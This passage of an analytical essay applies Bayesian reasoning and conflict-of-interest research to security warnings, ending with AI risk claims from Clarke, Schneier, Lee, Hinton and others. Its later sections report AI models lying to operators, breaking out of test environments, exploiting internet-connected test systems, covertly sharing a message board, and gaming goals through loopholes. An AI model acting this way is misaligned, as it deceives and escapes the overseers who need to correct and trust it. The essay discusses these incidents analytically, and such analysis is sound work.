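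The book then applies the coefficient to seven open cases, including AI and the Internet of Things, without endorsing any of them. Its expert on connected devices is Joe Weiss, an engineer who had known Clarke since 2002 and warns about the security of industrial control systems. Hackers have since sabotaged such systems in French supermarkets, so Weiss and many others correctly warned of this kind of danger.

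The book's example for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could escape human control. The blogger Bayesian Investor thought the book described his concerns fairly well but overstated how many experts shared them. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert in the field expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, and Bayesian Investor replied that fewer than half did. Even if true, the claim would be strange, because a Cassandra is supposed to be someone other experts disbelieve.

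### Richard Clarke's own record

Clarke was the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator when George W. Bush took office in January 2001. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that within four days he sent a memo asking for an urgent cabinet meeting about al-Qaeda. In June he asked to leave the job because he thought the administration was not taking terrorism seriously. The cabinet meeting took place on 4 September, a week before the attacks.

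The show's host introduced Clarke as the man who predicted the September 11 attacks when nobody else would listen. Clarke claims less in *Warnings*, where he names others who gave the same warning, including the director of the CIA, and says that none of them foresaw the time, place or method. He was right about the kind of danger and its urgency, but he did not predict the specific attack.

Nine years later Richard Clarke was chairman of a security consultancy and was warning about cyberwar. Singel (2010), in *Richard Clarke's Cyberwar*, called Clarke's book fiction. Singel objected to the blackouts it wrongly blamed on hackers, to its claim, which was far from true, that the 2007 flood of traffic against Estonia was the largest ever seen, and to a scene in which a hacker sets a photocopier on fire. In *Book Review*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, who later warned about insecure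 routers, also complained of the book's fear-mongering but agreed with most of its policy proposals. Lieutenant General David Fadok of the US Air Force found the contents alarming but denied that the authors were alarmists.

Clarke had run the government's work against al-Qaeda, an organisation that had already bombed American embassies and a warship. He had secret intelligence about its plans and was warning superiors who did not want to hear it. When he warned about cyberwar, he was describing attacks that no country had ever carried out, to readers who might buy his book or hire his firm. Being right in 2001 showed that he understood terrorists, but it was much weaker evidence that he could tell how many people would die if hackers attacked the power grid.

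He also does not fit his own description of a Cassandra as someone who has never predicted a disaster before. He had been warning about cyberthreats since at least 1998, according to a review quoted in The Week's *Cyber War*.

Clarke has corrected himself on some points. In 2019 he told The Cipher Brief that the terrorist cyberattacks people had feared for more than twenty years had never come. He also withdrew the claim in *Cyber War* that no company could defend itself against a foreign state. He now thought a company that spent 8 to 10 per cent or more of its computing budget on security was "probably immune to attack". This reassuring message also suited his business interests, since he was a consultant who advised companies on security.

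We can't assume his critics were right about every warning either. Singel was right about the blackouts and the photocopier, but he dismissed as fantasy the idea that foreign governments had planted hidden access in American power plants. The Chinese intrusions that American agencies reported in 2024 have made that idea much harder to dismiss.

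## How much an interest should lower belief in a warning

Richard Clarke chaired a security consultancy when he warned about cyberwar, and almost everyone behind the other warnings also stood to gain something. Most readers who notice such an interest believe the warning somewhat less, without asking how much less they should believe it. They can use probability theory to calculate the reduction, which in some cases should be zero.

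### When motive matters

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of its source. A speaker's motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true. It also stops mattering to anyone who can examine the evidence, as happened with the flaws in AMD's chips once outside experts had reproduced them.

Most people cannot test a chip, though, and have to take somebody's word. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. A novice who can confirm an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion has direct grounds for believing it, whoever makes the argument. Otherwise, the novice has to rely on facts about the expert. In Goldman's example, someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describing the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the voice until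 they look up and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The blindfold removes the reason for accepting the descriptions, although they may still be true. An interest can also weaken the reason for believing an expert, but it seldom removes it completely.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide for novices, and that an expert's interests are among the easiest things to find out. Novices may therefore rely on interests too much. He claims only that a novice should prefer the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence of the other's bias and nothing else to go on. He does not assume that biased experts lie. A witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire needs a reputation for strong testimony, and may come to believe that testimony. Cornelia Dean's *Making Sense of Science* gives the example of men with prostate cancer, who often find that surgeons recommend surgery and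 radiologists recommend radiation.

Largely ignoring anyone with an interest makes sense if someone without a stake knows as much, or if the interested party would say the same thing whatever the facts. It is a mistake when the interested party knows most. Outside analysts dismissed the national Y2K coordinators as self-serving, and then made worse forecasts than the coordinators did. Don Moore, who studies conflicts of interest, came close to recommending that people ignore interested parties in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, where he called for eliminating conflicts instead of merely disclosing them. His advice is for people who write a profession's rules. A hospital deciding whether to believe a security vendor cannot eliminate the vendor's interest, and can only refuse to listen.

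### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, has a simple form when chances are written as odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a warning is as evidence. It is the probability of hearing the warning if the threat is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the threat is not.

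Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a threat is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert warns about 80 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. The expert's warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 8 ÷ 17, or 47 per cent. A vendor warns about 95 per cent of real threats and 50 per cent of false ones, so its ratio is 1.9, and its warning raises the probability to 17 per cent.

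| What the hospital hears | Probability if the threat is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the threat is real, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Vendor warns | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Someone who always warns does so again | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Disinterested expert says nothing | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2% |
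| Vendor says nothing | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible threats, 100 are real. The expert issues 170 warnings and is right in 80 cases. The vendor issues 545 and is right in 95. The vendor misses fewer real threats, but each of its warnings is less likely to be right, because 450 of them are false alarms.

No warning in the table lowers the chance below the 10 per cent the hospital started with. As a speaker becomes more eager to warn, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, where the warning is no evidence either way. A warning would be evidence of safety only if it were more likely when the threat was unreal than when it was real. A wish to sell things does not normally produce that pattern, because real threats also help vendors sell. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a threat is fake because the vendor profits from the warning.

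The vendor's silence is more informative than its warning. If a company that warns about half of all threats that aren't real stays silent about this one, the chance that the threat is real falls to about 1 per cent, lower than if the disinterested expert had stayed silent. But this inference holds only if the vendor knew about the threat and could have made money by mentioning it. Security firms seldom write about attacks on activists, who cannot afford their products, so their silence about such attacks is very weak evidence that the attacks aren't happening.

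These percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how often real vendors warn about unreal threats, and the answer depends heavily on that rate. If the vendor raised false alarms about 20 per cent of unreal threats instead of 50, its warning would lift the chance that the threat is real to about 35 per cent. The rate may also vary between parts of the same warning. In the cases from Y2K to the AI disputes of 2026, the danger usually existed, but every damage forecast that could be checked was too high. A vendor's claim that a threat exists therefore deserves a smaller discount than its estimate of the damage.

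### When weak evidence counts against a warning

A warning from an interested party can justify lowering one's belief in a threat if that party had every reason to show strong evidence but showed only weak evidence.

The reasoning comes from economists' work on salesmen. In Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), a furnace salesman shows a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. A sensible buyer wonders about any competitors missing from the chart. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1979) had shown that rational buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis in 1981.

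Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10, and sellers can prove their grade or stay silent, but cannot lie. The seller of a grade 10 product shows proof. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product is at best a 9 and on average a 5, so the seller of a 9 gains by showing proof too. The same then applies to the seller of an 8, and so on down, until only the seller of a grade 1 product has no reason to show proof.

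The vendor in the worked example may behave in the same way. Suppose it has a convincing demonstration for 70 per cent of real threats and, because tests can mislead, for 5 per cent of unreal ones, and that it always shows a demonstration when it has one. A warning with a demonstration then has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises the chance that the threat is real from 10 to 61 per cent. The vendor warns without a demonstration in 25 per cent of real cases (95 − 70) and 45 per cent of unreal ones (50 − 5), so the ratio for such a warning is 0.56 and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. It falls because a vendor so keen to persuade would have shown a demonstration if it had one, whereas a disinterested expert might not have bothered.

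The researchers who blamed AI for 80 per cent of ransomware attacks cited a forecast as their evidence that one gang used AI. Readers could fairly infer that the researchers had found no better evidence.

Missing evidence is a weaker sign that a speaker is hiding a bad result when the speaker has another reason to hold back, such as secrecy rules or a fear of helping criminals. It is also a weaker sign when evidence is expensive to collect, because a vendor may not have run a test at all.

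Listening to several interested parties may help. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between such parties is generally not enough to get all the relevant facts to a naive or ill-informed listener, and that a shrewd, well-informed listener may not need it. The benefit presumably depends largely on whether the competitors want different things. Two security vendors compete for customers, but both gain when customers are afraid. A device maker and the researcher accusing it have opposite interests, so each has a reason to publish what the other leaves out.

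Even a speaker who must reveal everything can mislead by choosing what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and must by law report the full result of an investigation, but decides how to investigate. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, half of them wrongly, although nobody has lied and the judge has reasoned correctly.

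A vendor can do much the same with a test that sets off alarms on healthy systems, so customers should ask how often the test gives the same result when nothing is wrong. University of Michigan researchers did this with the short sellers' evidence on heart implants.

### Talk that costs nothing

Vendors often make claims that nobody can verify. Economists call such claims cheap talk, because a speaker can make a false one as easily as a true one. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows something the listener does not, and the two want somewhat different responses to it. The speaker reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies.

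Suppose threats range in severity from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely, and a client wants to match its spending to the severity. The vendor knows the severity but would like the client to spend as if it were 10 points higher. The vendor cannot credibly report precise figures, because it would add 10 to each of them, the client would learn to subtract 10, and the vendor would then add 20.

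The client can still learn something from vague warnings. Suppose the vendor calls threats below 30 "minor" and all others "serious". The client treats "minor" as a severity of 15 and "serious" as 65, the middle of each range. For a threat of exactly 30, the vendor would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. It prefers the client's response to "minor" for milder threats and the response to "serious" for worse ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the vendor wanted a response only 1 point above the true severity, instead of 10, it could credibly use as many as seven grades. If it wanted 25 or more extra points, the client could learn nothing from anything it said.

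This fits the finding that warnings were better at identifying dangers than at measuring them. A client can learn something from a vendor that calls a threat serious, and much less from one that says it will cost $10.5 trillion. But the client in the model knows how much the vendor wants to exaggerate, while real clients have to guess.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes, and most security warnings fall somewhere between them. A company risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit if it invents an attack, but it seldom risks either if it overestimates next year's losses.

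### Many voices, one source

If a second disinterested expert independently gave the same warning, the hospital could multiply the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, which would raise the chance from 47 to 88 per cent. Warnings from three independent vendors alone, each with a ratio of 1.9, would raise the chance only to 43 per cent, slightly less than a warning from one disinterested expert would.

Multiplying in this way is wrong when one speaker is repeating another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. How much a second speaker adds depends on how likely that person is to agree with the first when the claim is true, compared with when it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the additional likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who repeats only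 40 per cent of what a guru says therefore also adds nothing, if they are as likely to repeat the false claims as the true ones.

By this test, the many people who quoted McAfee's trillion dollars or Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast add almost nothing to the original.

People can add support for a claim they first heard from someone else if they would have noticed had it been wrong. Goldman's example is an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague missed, and finds that they fail. Mozilla's programmers did something similar when they examined and repaired the flaws Mythos had reported in Firefox.

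A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman warns that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders, and that novices will find this hard to detect. If everyone in a field gains from the same fear, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different interests.

### What company money does to drug trials

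Nobody seems to have measured how interests affect security warnings, but medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and published trials usually name their funders.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared trials by funder. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure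 and low for the second. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials, still cites the second figure.

Studies differ widely on how strongly funding is linked to results. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 drug trials, in which results were favourable in 85 per cent of trials with an industry sponsor, 72 per cent with a non-profit sponsor and 50 per cent with a government sponsor. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with company funding. But a review of infant-formula trials found no significant link between funding and conclusions. It included only 11 trials known to have no industry funding, of which 7 were positive, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials. A study of cardiovascular trials found no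 link between industry involvement and the size of the effect, though only 12 per cent of its trials had no industry funding.

Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. That explanation does not fit trials that compare rival drugs, because rival companies cannot all be right that their own drug is better. In a study of trials that tested cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins against each other, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high if its maker had paid for the trial, though the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 4 to 93.

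Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Cochrane found that industry trials were no worse than others on most of these checks and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Readers of a security report can likewise give more weight to what the testers observed than to the conclusions in the press release.

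Cochrane's figure gives a rough idea of a moderate discount. Suppose a vendor issues 1.34 times as many warnings as the disinterested expert, and every additional one is false. Out of 1,000 possible threats it would issue about 228 warnings, of which 80 would be right, so each warning would raise the chance that the threat is real to 35 per cent, instead of the expert's 47. The vendor in the worked example exaggerates much more, issuing more than three times as many warnings as the expert. Real vendors may well fall between the two. Regulators and reviewers scrutinise drug trials, while hardly anyone checks a press release about hackers. Half of government-funded trials were already favourable in the study of 546, so company money could at most have doubled that share, whereas false security warnings have more room to multiply.

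### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Many professions require advisers to disclose their interests so that clients can discount the advice accordingly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can leave clients worse off, because they discount the advice too little and advisers exaggerate more.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiments in detail. In one, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

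The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Disclosure raised the advice by $4 and made the estimators more sceptical, but not sceptical enough to protect them. Their average error rose from $5.14 with a hidden conflict to $6.69 with a disclosed one. Their average guess with disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly right, but individual guesses were too scattered for that to help them.

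The coin jars were an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the effects on what people earned were similar to those in the coin experiment.

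Cain offers two explanations. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, as the vendor did in the cheap-talk example. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both mechanisms. Some clients also feel pressure to follow the advice after a disclosure, because refusing would look like an accusation.

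Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when advisers can gain a bad reputation, clients can punish them, or their profession has strong norms about putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In one, many advisers suggested figures outside the narrow range in which they knew the true value lay. A doctor or security consultant who exaggerates can usually claim, perhaps sincerely, to have made an honest judgement. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the difference in design is easy to verify. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars and gave advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still do harm, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

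The participants were mostly students playing for a few dollars, so the size of the effect may be quite different when a security budget is at stake. Still, the results are a reason to stay skeptical when a speaker discloses an interest. Muddy Waters disclosed its bet against St. Jude when it published its report, yet it overstated the danger to patients.

A number can also influence people who know that they should ignore it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up, and others that it came from someone trying to push them down. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. This is the best argument for ignoring interested parties,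 at least on questions of quantity. A company that wants to know what an attack might cost should write down its own estimate before reading the vendor's.

### When a doubtful warning justifies action

Whether to act depends on the cost of acting as well as on the chance that the threat is real. A precaution is worth buying if

chance of the loss × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

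so the chance must exceed the cost divided by the loss. Suppose the hospital could spend $600,000 to prevent a loss of $5 million. It should act if the chance is above 12 per cent. At 10 per cent it should keep its money, but the vendor's warning raises the chance to 17 per cent, which is enough. The hospital would be right to act even though it thinks the vendor is probably wrong. If the person who always warns had been the only one to speak, the chance would have stayed at 10 per cent and the hospital should have done nothing.

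If the possible loss were $60 million, the threshold would be 1 per cent. The hospital should buy the precaution without waiting for a warning, because its original estimate of 10 per cent already exceeded that threshold. People who defend a dubious warning by pointing to the enormous stakes are often right that something should be done, but the stakes do not make the warning more credible.

This reasoning fails if the hospital applies it to every warning it receives. Suppose 200 vendors each warn of a different threat and give it a 1 per cent chance of destroying the hospital this year, at a loss of $100 million. Each claim alone would justify spending up to $1 million, so together they would justify up to $200 million, twice what the hospital could lose. If the estimates were right and the threats were independent, the hospital would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the year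 (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A hospital that has been open for decades can be sure that most of these estimates are far too high, even if it cannot tell which.

The argument also encourages exaggeration, because doubling the claimed loss halves the probability needed to justify action, and a vendor can easily claim a larger loss. Interested parties have been least reliable about the size of losses, so the hospital should estimate its own and demand better evidence as the claimed catastrophe grows. Precautions can also do harm, as the American swine flu vaccine appeared to do in 1976, and money spent on one threat can't be spent on another. The hospital therefore has to compare precautions and buy those that prevent the most loss per dollar.

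Precautions that work against many threats do well in that comparison. Suppose good backups would save the hospital from any of 20 threats, each with a true chance of 0.1 per cent. No single threat would justify spending more than $100,000 on backups, but together they justify spending almost $2 million, and the hospital does not have to decide which of the 20 vendors to believe.

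## Which claims about AI the discount reaches

Backups would help a hospital whichever vendor is right, but it can't buy a product to find out whether AI might escape human control. Politicians and reporters ask security professionals about both sorts of problem. Most of the answers make one of four claims, which differ in who profits from them and how much a security professional can know about them.

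| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | How far outsiders can check it | How much lies within security expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will strengthen attackers | Vendors, consultancies and trainers (sales), agencies (budgets), AI companies that sell to defenders | Well for what a model can do in tests, poorly for how much real crime depends on it | Most of it, but not how fast AI will improve |
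| AI products are themselves insecure | Firms that test or protect them, researchers who find the flaws | Very well, by attacking the product | Almost all of it |
| AI may escape human control or cause extinction | Safety groups, authors and AI companies (publicity, funding, influence), but few security firms | Investigators can study escapes from tests; nobody can test extinction | How an AI got out, but not why it tried or how capable its successors will be |
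| Established security controls can manage the danger | Vendors of the controls, AI companies, opponents of regulation | Well against today's agents, hardly at all against future ones | How the controls work, but not the abilities of the AI they would have to stop |

### What a security firm can sell

The sales motive is strongest for claims about stronger attackers and insecure AI products, because a worried customer can buy protection against both. In Cyber Magazine (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which sells training to defenders, said that defenders without AI agents could not match the speed of AI-assisted attacks "regardless of their technical skill".

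Outsiders can test whether a model writes exploits, but it is harder for them to find out what criminals do with it. AI companies can see some of this use. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings quoted in Schneier (2026), *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, agents did more and more of the reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the important results. Propagandists used AI to produce a great deal of material, which often attracted little genuine interest. So showing that an attacker used AI does not establish that AI made the attack more harmful.

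Claims that an AI product is insecure require the least trust from readers, even though testers and vendors profit from them, because anyone with access to the product can try the attack. Outside experts did this with AMD's chips.

Few security firms have anything to sell to a customer who expects AI to cause human extinction. People who warn of it are more likely to gain publicity, research money or influence over policy than sales, and many of them work in AI rather than security. Some of their warnings are also poor marketing for AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction.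 Security experts see a familiar fight*.

This could change if AI companies start paying outside firms to contain their agents. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at HackerOne, told Hall that a motivated group of 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually "figure out a way". HackerOne sells security testing, so it could profit much more easily from fear that agents will escape than from fear of extinction.

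People who claim that established controls can manage the danger often sell those controls, so the sales motive matters here again. *A Reasoned Take on Mythos for Security Leaders*, by the vendor Kudelski Security, denied that Mythos and its successors would cause "a vulnerability apocalypse", at least in the foreseeable future. Matt Hartman, the former official who said that companies could restrict and monitor their agents, is now chief strategy officer at Merlin Group, a cybersecurity business.

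The flyingpenguin blog post *How SANS Mythos Marketing Disappoints Defenders* accuses SANS, HackerOne and others in the security industry of protecting their sales by favouring remedies that prolong the danger and the alarm about it. It points out that a 30-page SANS briefing on Mythos never mentions memory-safe programming languages, which prevent the kind of error behind about 70 per cent of the flaws that Microsoft catalogues. Readers can check that the briefing leaves these languages out, but they can't check why. SANS could also make money from courses on rewriting old code, and its briefing did suggest using AI to remove unnecessary software.

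### Interest and distance from the field

A speaker's stake in a subject and their lack of expertise in it are separate reasons for doubt. A stake makes people more willing to warn without good grounds. Lack of expertise makes them worse at telling good grounds from bad, so they may be too alarmed or too calm.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at Trail of Bits, which had checked the AMD flaws, stayed close to his expertise. He told Hall that the recent AI break-ins had "generally been security incidents" and that better security practice was an attainable place to start. He would not predict the future and admitted that aligning AI looked much harder than his own work. Anthropic's account of its own incidents suggests why he was right to be careful. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed its operations, because staff had left test systems connected to the internet. In September, after finding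 a fourth incident, it put more weight on its models' biased reasoning and recklessness. A security engineer can explain the open connection but has no special knowledge of why a model took advantage of it.

Tom Johansmeyer went further from his field in RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, arguing that fear of AI was repeating the exaggerated fear of cyberwar and that people worried about extinction in the face of "evidence to the contrary". His evidence was about cyberwar, including Russia's disappointing results in Ukraine. It gives good reason to doubt that hackers with AI will paralyse a country, but it has little to do with whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

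Reassurance about controls can hide the same gap. Security professionals know how monitoring and network segmentation affect today's intruders, but whether those controls would hold against much more capable AI depends on what that AI could do, which is also the hard part of the extinction question. The September objections to Amodei mostly avoided this problem because they concerned botnets, police takedowns and hardware.

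A reader who applies both discounts has to combine them correctly. Suppose a specialist recognises 80 per cent of real threats and mistakes 10 per cent of unreal ones for real, while an outsider recognises 60 per cent of real threats and mistakes 30 per cent of unreal ones for real. Disinterested people warn only when they think they see a threat. Interested people also warn half the time when they see none. These assumptions give the following likelihood ratios.

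| Who warns | Probability if the threat is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested specialist | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Disinterested outsider | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Interested specialist | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Interested outsider | 80% | 65% | 1.2 |

The ratio for an interested outsider is 1.2, so their warning raises a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real to 12 per cent. Distance alone divides the ratio by four, and interest alone divides it by about five, but applying both cuts in full would give 8 ÷ 4 ÷ 5 = 0.4. That would wrongly treat the warning as evidence of safety and lower the chance to about 4 per cent. Interest lowers the ratio by adding groundless warnings that obscure what the speaker knows, and this has less effect on an outsider, who knew less to begin with.

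Counting the same doubt twice is even easier when a speaker has a track record. Clarke and Knake's forecast of thousands of deaths in fifteen minutes may have been too high because Clarke had a book and a consultancy to promote, or because neither man was an expert on how cities cope with blackouts. If a reader already trusts Clarke less because that forecast has fared badly, that discount covers both causes. Discounting him again for the consultancy and again for the missing expertise would count one failure three times. A further discount makes sense only for something the record doesn't reflect, such as a new employer or a new subject.

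The two doubts also need different remedies. A reader worried about a speaker's interest should look for someone who would gain from the opposite conclusion, while a reader worried about the speaker's distance from the subject should ask someone who studies it. It may be impossible to do both at once, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it.

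### Bruce Schneier and the word "extinction"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Schneier, who had warned Congress about insecure devices in 2016, also signed.

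Two days later, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence he signed as comparing AI to other dangers that deserve serious attention but not panic, and he conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction". He added that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

This ran slightly against Schneier's interest, because he had to admit to misreading one sentence and gave up his part in a famous warning, though it also suited his reputation as a critic of fear-mongering. For anyone who counts signatures, at least one signatory did not believe the part that made the headlines. Schneier agreed with three critics who thought most of the other signatories expected runaway AI to be a long way off, but that was the critics' impression, not a survey result.

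Schneier's name later helped to promote an even stronger claim, made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he calls it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI" and says that sceptics and believers alike need to understand its arguments. He does not say that he accepts them, but a shopper who sees a security expert's name under that title may assume that he does.

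By 2026 Schneier was more worried about AI, but still not about extinction. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), which began as a speech to a hackers' conference in August, he argues that the most destabilising kind of AI hacking is potentially the kind AI does on its own, without malice. An AI system may reach its goal in a way its designers never wanted. When one researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier expects AI to find similar loopholes in tax codes and financial rules, perhaps without anyone noticing.

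He had made that argument in a 2022 book, so he gains a little if it seems to be coming true. He also knows software better than tax law, and an accountant could judge a supposed tax loophole more reliably. His older, calmer view has held up less well. In 2018 he expected people to see any new security risks from AI "coming long before they get here", and he repeated this in 2023. OpenAI then trained models for months without noticing that the models shared a message board.

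### Rob T. Lee's call for an investigation

In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable", and then briefed American senators with the researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Lee (2026) replied in *Secure What Is Already Here* that the risk was not zero but that catastrophe was not inevitable. This is consistent with Hinton's figure, which leaves a 90 per cent chance that AI will not kill everyone within the decade.

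Lee proposed testing how much people believe such numbers by asking who is cashing in their retirement savings. This is a poor test because someone who agrees with Hinton will still probably need a pension, and Americans who withdraw the money before they are about 60 usually pay a 10 per cent penalty on top of income tax. Passing the test would not make anyone right, either. Edward Yourdon moved to rural New Mexico before the Year 2000 bug struck because he feared for the cities, but they were fine.

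Lee's main proposal is better. When a model lies to its operators or breaks out of a test environment, he wants trained investigators to treat it as an incident, with a timeline, evidence and a cost, rather than as "a personality quirk to study". He complained that none of the three researchers in the Senate room had spent a career in security or forensics, the work of reconstructing what an intruder did. Lee has spent his career in that field, and CXOTalk's *The AI Attack Lifecycle* lists the NSA, the CIA and the security firm Mandiant among his former employers.

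The proposal serves Lee's interests, because more investigations would bring SANS more students and his profession more influence. He is also well qualified to make it, and there is already evidence that such work is useful. Most of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from an investigation by METR, which Cotra helped with. But METR evaluates AI models, so safety researchers had begun doing forensic work without waiting for Lee's field.

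Lee used the same case to argue that an AI botnet would be expensive. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent roughly $400,000 on AI services in six days to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI's own clean-up took three million hours of processor time, worth between $4 million and $15 million. But these figures cover only investigation and clean-up, and Lee acknowledged that nobody had published what the attack itself cost. If it was cheap to launch, the high cost of cleaning up would make it more worrying.

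He was more restrained about attackers in this essay than in the July magazine. He expected AI to help smash-and-grab criminals, but doubted that anyone would trust an AI agent with an operation like Volt Typhoon, which depended on staying hidden for years. He offered no forecast about extinction, and wrote that predicting whether humanity will exist in five years is not his profession's job. Senators can therefore take his advice about evidence, but it doesn't help them judge whether Hinton's 10 per cent is too high.

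### Ori Segal on the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI attacks. Binance had not yet explained how the thieves got in.

It did so on 3 November. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the operation began in June. The hackers compromised two engineers' computers with a bogus job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. They were still stealing almost four hours after the first theft.

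Ori Segal, who runs the Israeli security start-up Cyvore, listed these steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a tampered tool for installing code, reused passwords and an employee account with too many permissions. "None of it required a model," he said. The only new step came on 20 October, when the attackers used one of Binance's AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

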